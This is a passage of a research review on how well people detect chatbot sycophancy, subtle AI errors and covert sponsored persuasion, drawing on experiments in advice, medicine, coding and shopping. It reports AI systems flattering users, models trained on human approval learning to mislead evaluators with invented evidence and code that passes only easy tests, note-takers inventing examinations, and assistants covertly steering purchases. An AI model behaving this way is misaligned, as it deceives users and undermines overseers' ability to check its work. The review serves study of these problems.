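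Neither the students' scores on the screening quiz nor how often they used chatbots predicted whether they noticed the sycophancy. This seems to contradict the argument, but the analysis would have detected only a very strong relationship, because only seven students noticed, all 24 were novices, and it estimated the effects of five factors at once.

The seven students also show that users can sometimes notice sycophancy without knowing the right answer. One said that the less sycophantic chatbot "gave me ideas that I didn't think of before". A user can recognise an idea as new without being able to tell whether it is correct. Users need to know the subject to recognise a single unwarranted agreement, but they can notice that a chatbot never objects by comparing it with one that does. Most people don't have a second chatbot to compare, and those who do must still work out whether its objections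 are any good.

The experiment made the difference between the chatbots larger than it would normally be, because students had to start with their own hypotheses and the list of misconceptions made the honest chatbot unusually corrective. However, most students exchanged only two to ten messages with each chatbot, and people who use one for months may learn more about its habits.

### When people trust the chatbot that flatters them

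Personal advice is even harder to check than a computer program, which at least produces a score. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all four, the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Each participant read one reply, which either took their side or told them they were in the wrong.

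In the third experiment, 800 people talked with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns about a real conflict from their lives. The researchers had instructed it to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified, and to stay polite and empathic in both cases.

| Effect of the sycophantic version | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief of being in the right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
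| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. They also had more trust in the sycophantic version's competence and integrity, and were more inclined to use it again. Those who believed that an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who believed that a person had, but it swayed them just as much. A reply that took their side had much the same effect on their judgment of the dispute whether its style was warm and chatty or neutral.

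Each participant saw only one version, so the experiments can't show whether anyone could tell the two apart. The difference did affect the ratings, so participants registered it in some form. Similarly, a better face-recognition model raised ratings among people who couldn't say when the model had changed. In these experiments, though, participants gave higher ratings to the version that left people more certain of a doubtful position.

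Whether this preference was a mistake depends on the experiment. In the imagined disputes, the sycophantic reply contradicted the forum's verdict, which served as an outside standard. The live conversations had no such standard. Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose conflicts in which either side might have a point, and they instructed the version they call non-sycophantic to find the participant at fault regardless. Participants who rated that version lower may simply have resented an unfair accusation. The researchers had no neutral version for comparison, because people often took neutral replies as agreement.

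### Did people find both versions equally objective?

An often-repeated finding from this work is that people called the sycophantic and critical chatbots objective at the same rate. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, a university news article, infers that users could not tell when an AI was overly agreeable. The evidence for this is thin. In an earlier preprint of this work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search participants' written reflections for remarks that the AI was objective, fair or unbiased. Such remarks appeared in 7% of reflections on the sycophantic version and 8% of those on the critical version.

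The analysis covers only people who happened to mention objectivity. More than nine in ten did not, and we can't tell what they thought. Cheng and colleagues call the analysis limited and exploratory for this reason. Equal rates also don't show that people confused the two, because each participant met only one. The reflections do show that some people took agreement for impartial judgment. This matters because, in the second experiment, sycophantic replies had a stronger effect on participants who considered the adviser more objective.

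This may be because sycophantic models rarely told users outright that they were right. One user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, and asked whether that was wrong. The model replied, without any compliment for a wary reader to notice, that his actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

Much of the sycophancy in the live conversations also consisted of omissions. The sycophantic version invited users to consider the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, far less often than the critical version did. Users can notice a compliment more easily than the absence of a question about how the other person felt.

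### Bias that people see only when it goes against them

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence on perceived impartiality. In its three experiments, 3,285 people talked with chatbots about four political topics. Hedrih (2026) describes the set-up in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which was told to validate their view, told to question it, or given no instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. In the second, 1,019 people discussed abortion, immigration and healthcare with GPT-5. The third, with 1,183 people, added Claude and Gemini.

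People rated the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. The disagreeable chatbots were indeed biased, since the researchers had told them to challenge whatever the participant believed, but the sycophantic ones were just as biased towards the participant's view. Participants evidently noticed bias only when it went against their own views. Conversations with the sycophantic chatbots left people with more extreme views and more certainty, while the disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect.

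The third experiment tested two parts of sycophancy separately. Some chatbots supplied facts for one side, while others only validated or disagreed with the user. The one-sided facts did most to make attitudes more extreme and certain, whereas the validation made the conversation enjoyable. If this holds more widely, users who watch for flattery may discount a chatbot's praise but still be influenced by its one-sided selection of facts.

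Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four personas of GPT-5.4-mini. They told an "objective" persona to put accuracy before agreement, told a soft and a hard sycophant to be agreeable to different degrees, and gave a baseline no special instructions. They then repeatedly challenged the model's answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Under this pressure, the objective persona was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the hard sycophant 8.7%.

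Then 200 people talked with one of the personas about policy questions such as a four-day working week, and another 198 used one to get feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the objective persona as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the baseline. They rated the baseline and the two sycophantic personas about the same.

A low rating for respect is not necessarily an error, because being contradicted can be unpleasant even when the other side is right. But if trustworthiness means giving correct answers and sticking to them, participants ranked these two personas in the wrong order.

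People may have rated the baseline and the hard sycophant similarly because they had little to notice. One was nearly seven times as accurate as the other, but that gap appeared when someone pressed the model to give up a factual answer. People who discuss plastic bans or want help with a complaint about headphones may never do that. Each study also had only about 50 people per persona, so a difference between two averages would have to exceed half a standard deviation to have an 80% chance of being detected.

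The baseline was itself fairly sycophantic. On questions about contested opinions, it agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the objective persona and 89.5% for the hard sycophant. People who are used to ordinary chatbots may therefore expect a good deal of agreement, which would explain why they noticed the persona that agreed less than the baseline but not the ones that agreed more.

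### Users who do catch it

Many users notice sycophancy, and some test for it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, searched Reddit's r/ChatGPT for 73 words related to sycophancy. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 and examined how people said they had recognised it.

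Many users looked for stock phrases, such as "Perfect" or "Beautiful" at the start of an answer, which are easy to spot but unreliable signs of sycophancy. A chatbot can praise a question and then answer it honestly, and the sycophantic chatbot in Bo and colleagues' experiment caused harm by agreeing with users, whether or not it complimented them. A user who relies on such phrases will mistake harmless politeness for sycophancy and miss neutrally worded endorsement.

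Other users tested the chatbot on things they already knew. One start-up founder deliberately proposed weak business ideas and found that ChatGPT supported them all. This method, like planting errors to test a human reviewer, avoids the problem of missing knowledge because the user already knows the right answer. However, a chatbot may object to an obviously bad plan and still go along with a subtly bad one.

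Users also compared ChatGPT's answers with those of Claude or Gemini, or with books and search results. Some posed as a different person, or asked the same question with a different slant, to see whether the answer changed. Changing the slant requires no knowledge of the subject. If the woman with the café asks one day why she should invest her pension and the next day why she shouldn't, and the chatbot warmly agrees both times, she can tell that at least one answer is wrong, though not which.

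The posts show that users can notice sycophancy, but not how often they do. Noshin and colleagues found the posts by searching for words about sycophancy, so the sample excludes people who noticed nothing. Nobody checked whether the complaints were correct. One user remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and later versions as too agreeable, although OpenAI withdrew an update for excessive sycophancy in April 2025. The user may have meant an earlier version, but we can't tell from the posts.

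People who know that chatbots can be sycophantic may still not recognise it in a particular conversation. When Bo and colleagues asked their students about chatbots outside the experiment, 12 described times when one had twisted its answers to agree with them. Only four of those 12 had identified the sycophantic chatbot they had just used. Dan Jurafsky, senior author on the *Science* paper, argues in the Stanford article that users know models flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic.

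Some people recognise sycophancy and want it anyway. Noshin and colleagues found that some users dealing with trauma or isolation deliberately sought affirmation from ChatGPT.

### The question researchers have rarely asked

"Users don't notice sycophancy" can mean that they sense no difference between two chatbots, or that they sense a difference but draw the wrong conclusion from it. The experiments measured different things, so the evidence is stronger for one of these readings than for the other.

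| Experiment | What it measured | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues | Differences that people described after using both chatbots | Half reported no difference, though some of them had sensed one |
| Cheng and colleagues | Ratings by people who saw one version | A difference registered, and in the imagined disputes people favoured the worse adviser |
| Rathje and colleagues | Perceived bias, enjoyment and choice of chatbot | People sensed a slant but misjudged which chatbots had one |
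| Naveed and Fain | Ratings by people who used one persona | People sensed the objective persona's difference and trusted it less than the baseline |

The evidence that users misjudge sycophancy comes from thousands of participants, while the evidence that they notice nothing comes mainly from 12 students. None of these studies reports a forced-choice test in which ordinary users saw both chatbots' answers and had to pick the more sycophantic one, so we have no good estimate of d′ for sycophancy among chatbot users.

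Such a test would need two separate questions. The first is which answer agrees more with the person who asked. Novices could probably tell, since they can see that one answer endorses the idea and the other objects. The second is which answer agrees when it should not, and to judge that, novices would need to know whether the idea is good.

The score on the second question would also distinguish the two interpretations. People who perceive no difference would be right about half the time, while those who perceive it but take agreement as a sign of quality would pick the honest answer as the faulty one. Their score would be well below half and their d′ negative.

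## How often do users and experts miss subtle errors?

Errors are easier to study than sycophancy because many of them can be checked objectively. Researchers can run a program's tests or check an answer against a passage, then count the errors people missed. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used such checks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* to test whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human ratings, makes its mistakes harder to catch.

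Wen and colleagues trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Having people rate every answer during training costs too much, so they did what developers usually do and rewarded the models using an automatic substitute for human approval. For reading, they tried two substitutes, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

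People then judged answers from each model before and after this training, without knowing which version had written them. In the reading task, 35 freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. They could see the passage, the model's choice and its argument for that choice. In the programming task, ten computer science or electronics students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Participants earned more for correct verdicts.

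| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved | Mistaken verdicts overall | Approval of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | up 6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | up 9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 14.3 points |

Wen and colleagues call it a false positive when an evaluator approves a wrong answer. In terms of detecting errors, this is a miss. The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in their summary are in percentage points. After the models were trained, evaluators missed nearly two thirds of the errors in one reading test and nearly half of those in the programs, although the models had barely improved at either task.

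The evaluators could have become more lenient or less able to see errors. Greater leniency would lead them to approve more wrong answers but reject fewer right ones. We can check this roughly from the totals in the table if we assume that the share of right answers stayed the same. Approving a wrong answer raises both mistakes and approvals, while rejecting a right answer raises mistakes and lowers approvals. With the task-specific reward, mistakes rose by 15.6 points and approvals by only 6.0, so wrongful rejections must have risen by half the difference, or about 5 points. Wrongful rejections stayed level in programming and fell by about 1 point with the general reward. Greater leniency alone would have reduced them in all three cases, so the evaluators had probably become less able to see errors.

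The participants did not put less effort into checking the trained model. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions with both models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540).

Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself when it was wrong, for instance by starting to defend one option and ending up defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator who saw made-up figures wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied on running tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator thought of but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

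The programming result follows partly from the experiment's design. The reward was based on the way evaluators check programs, so a model could earn it by passing easy tests while failing hard ones. But the miss rate rose just as much for the reading model, whose general reward came from ordinary public votes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. Both models had about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

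Later studies mostly count how many of a finished system's errors people catch. They support the finding that miss rates are high, but they don't test whether training on human approval raised those rates.

### Do wrong answers look different?

People who don't know the answer to a question can still look for signs, such as hedging or vagueness, that the model doesn't know it either. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) examined whether such signs appear in the answers of a small language model that Apple offers to app developers and that runs on the user's device.

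They collected 3,019 short answers that the model had given with high stated confidence, of which 858 were right and 2,161 wrong. They then trained a classifier to predict whether each answer was right using only 15 features that any user can see, including length, readability, hedging and stated confidence. Its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.548. This is the probability that, given one right and one wrong answer at random, the classifier will rate the wrong one as more likely to be wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Since this is in effect a forced choice between two answers, the AUROC converts to a d′ of 0.17. A second type of classifier reached 0.566, or a d′ of 0.24.

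Pandey and colleagues describe this as statistically equivalent to chance because their equivalence test showed that both classifiers fell short of 0.60, the level they considered the minimum for a useful filter. The first classifier still did better than guessing, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.525 to 0.571.

No human judges took part. The 15 features leave out what the answers mean, so someone who knows the subject could do much better than the classifier. The result applies best to users who know nothing about the question and can judge only by style. These users might well do worse than the classifier, since they haven't seen thousands of labelled examples. The model's own statements of confidence don't help them, because they average almost 99% whether it is right or wrong.

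The paper also states that the Apple model's confident errors are harder to detect than those of any comparable model. Its own figures contradict this, since the classifier scored 0.542 on Google's Gemma. The classifier did somewhat better on two other small models, Llama (0.591) and Ministral (0.641).

Users could learn more by asking the same question again and checking whether the answers agree. When Pandey and colleagues did this with five answers per question, the AUROC rose to 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on mathematics. But few people ask a question five times, and those who do would still miss an error that the model repeats consistently.

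### Experts checking drafts in their own field

Doctors increasingly approve text that AI has drafted, including replies to patients and consultation notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that two of the three commercial note-taking systems they audited had written notes of telephone consultations that included physical examinations that never happened. A clinician would have to sign such a note, and later readers would take the examination as fact.

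The same paper cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues, who planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians who reviewed the drafts missed between 67% and 75% of the errors. They missed factual errors and omissions at about the same rate. If a second physician independently checked every draft and did as well as the first, about half the errors would still get past both.

*One note in three* (2026), an audit of the same three note-taking systems, cites further evidence that clinicians miss errors. In a vendor's preprint, unassisted clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI-written notes, while the vendor's automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. If the reviewer was always right, the clinicians found errors in about a quarter as many notes as they should have. But the vendor has an interest in that conclusion, and some of the reviewer's extra findings may be false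 alarms.

Experts sometimes flag more than machines do. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), physicians flagged errors in 57 of 100 drafts, while two versions of an AI reviewer flagged errors in 43 and 36. The physicians flagged more problems with clinical reasoning and far fewer with communication and readability. The study had no answer key, so the physicians' higher count may reflect better error detection, stricter standards or both.

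A study can separate these only if it includes sound items as well as faulty ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), which included both, experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, with planted errors among the ratings, and said how much they agreed with each one. They agreed less with the wrong ratings, and their agreement distinguished wrong ratings from sound ones with an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.77, or a d′ of about 1.0. But they caught only 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

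These figures are consistent with each other if the experts were reluctant to object. With a d′ of 1.0, someone who catches 41% of errors should wrongly flag about 10% of sound ratings, which gives a criterion of 0.75. This estimate is rough because it applies one d′ to errors of all sizes and assumes bell curves of equal width. Still, it suggests that the experts had doubts about many errors they didn't flag. With the same sensitivity but a threshold at the midpoint, they would have caught about 70% of errors and wrongly flagged 30% of sound ratings.

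Experts who noticed an error also often failed to act on it. In *EduPanel*, they rarely revised their own ratings. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians tended to rate biased AI answers neutrally or negatively, but their own diagnoses afterwards often stayed the same or got worse. That study's confidence intervals are very wide, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Even so, asking people whether an answer is wrong may overestimate how well they protect themselves from it.

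### Developers who thought their code was secure

Security flaws can be hard for reviewers to catch because insecure code can still do everything its author wants. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 professional developers two Java programming tasks. One was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to let a desktop program read a Gmail user's unread message count. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and the other without AI. All of them knew that the researchers would evaluate both correctness and security.

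In the Gmail task, 20 of the 22 developers with Copilot got their code to work, compared with 10 of the 22 without it. But no solution in either group was fully secure. For example, none of the connection programs checked that the server's name matched its certificate, so an attacker could have posed as the server.

After each task, developers said whether they agreed that they had solved it securely. They disagreed after only 3 of the 44 tasks done with Copilot and 8 of the 44 done without it. The difference was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that Copilot made developers more complacent. According to Mousavi and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Perry and colleagues did find that people with an AI assistant were more likely to overestimate the security of their code.

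These are self-assessments rather than reviews, and d′ can't be calculated from them because none of the code was secure, so false alarms were impossible. The developers had also just finished the code they were judging, which probably made it harder to judge accurately than someone else's.

Developers could have found some of the flaws easily by asking the assistant. Mousavi and colleagues later reopened 38 of the Copilot sessions and told the assistant to improve the code according to security best practices. It fixed 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified encryption protocol and 42% of the missing name checks, but missed several flaws in the Gmail task. Only two developers had deliberately raised security with the assistant, and one of them received useful recommendations but left the task without applying them.

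Developers who know about a risk don't always mention it to an AI assistant. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security and then watched them write code with an assistant. None included security requirements in the first prompt, even those who had described the relevant vulnerabilities in the interview.

### Does expertise raise sensitivity or only suspicion?

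Experienced reviewers might catch more errors because they are better at spotting them or because they are more suspicious, and many tests can't distinguish between the two. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, for instance, radiologists with ten, six and three years of experience checked 300 reports that all contained errors, so the test couldn't measure how often they would have objected to an error-free report.

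*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

We treat a wrong suggestion as the signal, so a radiologist scores a hit by giving the correct rating despite a wrong suggestion and raises a false alarm by departing from a correct one. The published percentages then convert to hit and false-alarm rates as follows.

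| Experience | Correct despite a wrong suggestion | Departed from a correct suggestion | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | −0.02 | 0.84 |
| Moderate | 24.8% | 18.7% | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 0.81 | 0.52 |

The most experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the least experienced, and they rejected slightly fewer correct ones. If they had simply been more suspicious of all suggestions, both rates would have been higher, so experience did make them better at telling wrong suggestions from correct ones. These rates measure detection only roughly, because they are group averages and because a radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion but chose another wrong category is counted as missing the error. Even the best group answered incorrectly more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

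*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists more often agree with incorrect AI output. According to the review, people defer to AI more when an answer is hard to verify. It also reports that the AI's explanations don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

However, rank can be a poor guide to an individual's ability. *Can AI write reports like a radiologist?* had five doctors read 125 reports on spine scans and try to identify the 21 written by a language model. They were looking for AI authorship rather than errors, but hit and false-alarm rates are available for each reader. The orthopaedic surgeon caught 90.5% of the AI reports and the board-certified radiologist 66.7%, but the surgeon also mislabelled 24.0% of the human reports as AI-written, compared with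 the radiologist's 7.7%. Their ability to tell the two kinds of report apart was similar (d′ of 2.01 and 1.86). The surgeon caught more mostly because he or she was readier to label a report AI-written (criterion of −0.30, against the radiologist's 0.50).

The two residents in the same study had the highest and the lowest sensitivity of the five. One never mistook a human report for an AI one and reached a d′ of about 3.0 with the usual correction for small samples. The other scored −0.36, worse than guessing. Both values are uncertain because there were only 21 AI reports, but the gap between the residents is too wide to be due to chance alone.

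In programming, the link between experience and catching errors looks weaker. Bappy and colleagues compared engineers who started their careers before AI tools existed with others who adopted the tools mid-career or always used them. The grouping did not reliably predict how secure their code was, but the study's fifteen participants were too few to rule out a real effect. Years in the profession may also be a poor measure of security knowledge.

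### Haste, fluent wording and rare errors

The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' reading test had three minutes for a passage that takes about 15 minutes to read at normal speed, so they could only search it for support. The time limit probably explains part of their high miss rate, but not the increase after the model was trained, because the limit was the same for both versions. Since no evaluator had longer, the experiment doesn't show how many errors a reader with more time would have caught.

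Many people also limit their attention outside the laboratory. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study of how people oversee AI agents, one participant said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless". Others deliberately approved work they considered unimportant with little scrutiny, which is sensible if they judge the stakes correctly. Some kept prompting and approving actions while checking only whether the final result seemed to work. Several recognised a problem only when the output violated their expectations, which subtle errors, almost by definition, don't do.

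Evidence that fluent wording makes errors harder to spot is limited. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were fooled more often after training made the arguments more coherent, but the training also changed the arguments' content. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that assured language makes people more willing to accept AI advice, but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. A proper test would show people the same errors in polished and in clumsy prose.

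Rare errors are harder to catch for at least two reasons, one of which is attention. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research showing that people who monitor automated systems detect a signal less well the rarer it is and the longer they have been watching. The paper's own experiment was on language models, so it is only a second-hand source on people.

The other reason is that when only 2% of items are wrong, even a good reviewer's objections are mostly mistaken. The hypothetical reviewer Ada, for example, caught 16 errors but raised 98 false alarms. A reviewer who learns this will probably object less often and so miss more errors, even though their ability to recognize errors hasn't declined.

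Experiments usually show reviewers far more errors than they would see from an AI system that is wrong in 2% of cases. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists got a wrong suggestion in 12 of the last 40 cases (30%). When errors are rarer, reviewers have more reason to trust the system and less practice at catching its mistakes, so miss rates in daily use may well be higher than in the laboratory. High stakes could have the opposite effect, since a doctor checking a message to a real patient may take more care than a volunteer in an experiment.

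### Where reviewers do well

Human review can remove most serious errors from a draft. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that clinicians' editing cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, and a clinician who remembers the consultation can spot them. The review warns that omissions may be harder to find, because there is nothing on the page to correct. However, the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study were no better at catching visible errors than omissions.

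Radiologists also did well at finding common mistakes that researchers had inserted into reports, such as confusing left and right, misspelling a word or leaving something out. According to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, senior radiologists caught 89.3% of these errors, attending radiologists and residents 80.0%, and GPT-4 82.7%. The review doesn't give false alarm rates for the radiologists. It also doesn't describe the reports as AI-written, so they may have lacked the plausible, well-argued mistakes that a language model makes.

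*A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) found that physicians consistently flagged clinical notes with subtle inconsistencies of cause and effect that AI models often overlooked. One note recommended a treatment that didn't fit the patient's earlier circulation measurements. Physicians can find that error by comparing two parts of the note, but they may have to open the medical record to notice an error in a fluent reply to a patient.

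## Do people notice deception and hidden promotion?

Chatbots make unintended errors, but a company can also make its chatbot mislead people deliberately. For example, a shop could instruct its chatbot to recommend whatever earns the most commission and never to mention the commission. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how much such a chatbot can change people's choices and how many people notice the promotion, in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*.

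Two preregistered experiments included 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles. The system randomly marked a fifth of the books shown to each person as sponsored, so someone unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

Salvi and colleagues split the participants into five groups of about 400. One group used an ordinary search engine with the sponsored books at the top of each page of results. The other four groups talked to a shopping assistant that ran on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2. The assistant showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first.

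For one of these groups, the assistant was neutral and left the books' descriptions unchanged. For the other three, it was instructed to persuade people to take the sponsored book. The "strong" version was instructed to push hard without mentioning sponsorship, and the "subtle" version was also instructed to avoid arousing suspicion. In the "labelled" version, participants were warned that the chatbot would promote some books, and the word "Sponsored" appeared next to those books.

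Afterwards, participants said whether the recommendations had seemed biased. Those who said yes picked the favoured books from a list of everything they had seen.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Share of named books that were sponsored | "Detection accuracy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral assistant | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
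| Strong persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Subtle persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |

The last column shows the measure that Salvi and colleagues emphasise, which is the share of the books a person named that really were sponsored, with a zero for everyone who reported no bias. It combines noticing that something is wrong with knowing what it is. The two middle columns separate these and show that people mostly failed at noticing. The few who suspected the strong or subtle assistant usually named the right book.

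Compared with the search page, subtle persuasion led 18 more people in every hundred to choose a sponsored book. Only 3 more in every hundred reported bias, an increase that could be due to chance. No model was significantly more persuasive than the others.

Participants' satisfaction gave no sign of the steering either. They rated their overall experience at 4.16 out of 5 with both the neutral and the strongly persuasive assistant. When the researchers offered them a dollar instead of their book, 30% to 39% of each group kept the book, and the differences between groups weren't significant.

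Perhaps many of the steered participants had little to regret, because the catalogue came from readers' lists of the best books of the past two decades and the sponsored ones were chosen at random. A sponsored loan or medicine could be much worse than the alternatives.

### A rough d′ for steering

We can calculate a rough d′ from these reports by counting a report of bias as a hit when the assistant was persuading the person. The false alarm rate should come from people who weren't being steered. The closest match is the search group, 11.7% of whom reported bias. This gives a d′ of 0.43 for strong persuasion (95% CI about 0.2 to 0.6) and 0.14 for subtle persuasion (about −0.1 to 0.4). The second interval includes zero, so people may not have perceived the subtle persuasion at all. If people had to pick which of two conversations was steered, these values imply they would be right about 62%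 of the time for strong persuasion and 54% for subtle persuasion.

The search page also promoted the sponsored books by listing them first, so some of the reports counted as false alarms in this calculation may have been correct. But the people who made those reports named sponsored books only 24.4% of the time, and guessing would give about 20%, so most of them probably hadn't noticed the promotion. Even if half of their reports were correct, d′ would rise only to about 0.8 for strong persuasion and 0.5 for subtle persuasion. If the false-alarm rate is taken from the neutral assistant's group instead, d′ is 0.48 for strong persuasion and 0.19 for subtle persuasion.

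The calculation also treats each group as one judge with one threshold for reporting bias. Some people report bias much more readily than others, and pooling their answers makes the group's d′ lower than a typical member's.

The participants were also very cautious, reporting bias only when the evidence seemed strong to them (their criterion was about 1.0 for strong persuasion and 1.1 for subtle persuasion). With a threshold at the midpoint, 58% of the people exposed to strong persuasion would have reported bias, but so would 42% of those using the search page. Caution explains why so few people complained, but even without it they would have been poor at telling a steered conversation from an unsteered one.

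Salvi and colleagues asked only participants who had reported bias to name the favoured books. In a forced choice, where everyone had to pick the book the assistant was promoting, some who had noticed nothing might still have picked correctly. Similarly, some of Bo and colleagues' students could describe differences between their chatbots only after the interviewer pressed them.

### When people know that a seller is behind the chatbot

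People notice more when they know someone may be trying to influence them. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had 528 people in Britain talk to a GPT-4 shopping assistant for up to ten minutes and then choose between two novels by Haruki Murakami. They instructed the assistant to steer half of the participants towards *Norwegian Wood* and the other half towards *Kafka on the Shore*, without lying.

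Despite the paper's title, 61% of the participants said that the assistant had tried to influence them. But they had much more help than Salvi and colleagues' participants. They knew from the instructions that the assistant served a hypothetical seller who preferred to sell some books over others. They had only two books to watch, and they could earn £2 for correctly answering whether the assistant had steered them and in which direction.

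Everyone in this experiment was steered, so it couldn't measure how often people report steering that didn't happen, and a suspicious person could have been right by answering yes regardless. However, 96.3% of those who said yes named the right book. Someone guessing would name the wrong book half the time, so the 3.7% who were wrong suggest that only about 7% of them were guessing.

Participants' answers about the direction of steering also allow a rough estimate of d′ without a false alarm rate. Werner and colleagues assume that those who noticed nothing would have guessed the direction correctly half the time, which brings the share of correct answers to 78.4%. That corresponds to a d′ of about 1.6 between conversations steered towards one book and those steered towards the other. If a neutral conversation lies halfway between them, the d′ between a steered and a neutral conversation is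 about 0.8, nearly twice the value for Salvi and colleagues' strong persuasion.

Noticing the steering did not protect people from it. Reversing its direction would have changed the choices of about 36% of participants, and the effect was still clear among those who had noticed it. They may have thought the assistant's arguments were good even though they knew its motive, which can be reasonable. Even so, the share of people who notice steering can't be treated as the share who are safe from it.

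### Ads inside ordinary answers

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studied ads in a general-purpose chatbot, where people may expect them less than in a shop. The researchers told the 179 people they recruited that the study was about the chatbot's personality. Participants used it for everyday tasks such as planning meals, writing stories and drafting cover letters. One version had no ads, one promoted products in its answers without saying so, and one did the same but added a small "Sponsored" link below each answer that contained an ad. The chatbot promoted products about eight times per conversation on average.

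Between 67% and 88% of participants in the groups with ads noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant "felt like it was just giving suggestions", and others assumed that the chatbot mentioned LinkedIn or Coursera because these are popular and trustworthy. This was reasonable, because chatbots without advertising also recommend well-known brands. To tell an ad from an ordinary recommendation, a user would have to know what the chatbot would have recommended without the sponsor.

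With GPT-4o, people who saw unlabelled ads rated the chatbot as more credible and helpful than people who saw no ads. Some mistook the product links for references, which made the answers look better sourced. Each group had only about 30 people, so the difference in ratings is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that the ads put people off.

People did notice ads that didn't fit the task. In a teacher's cover letter, the chatbot inserted a sentence about using the design platform Canva to create "visually engaging classroom materials", and the teacher later gave this as an example of a problematic answer. Other participants repeatedly told the chatbot to leave products out. A real advertiser would presumably learn to avoid such clumsy placements, making its ads harder to notice.

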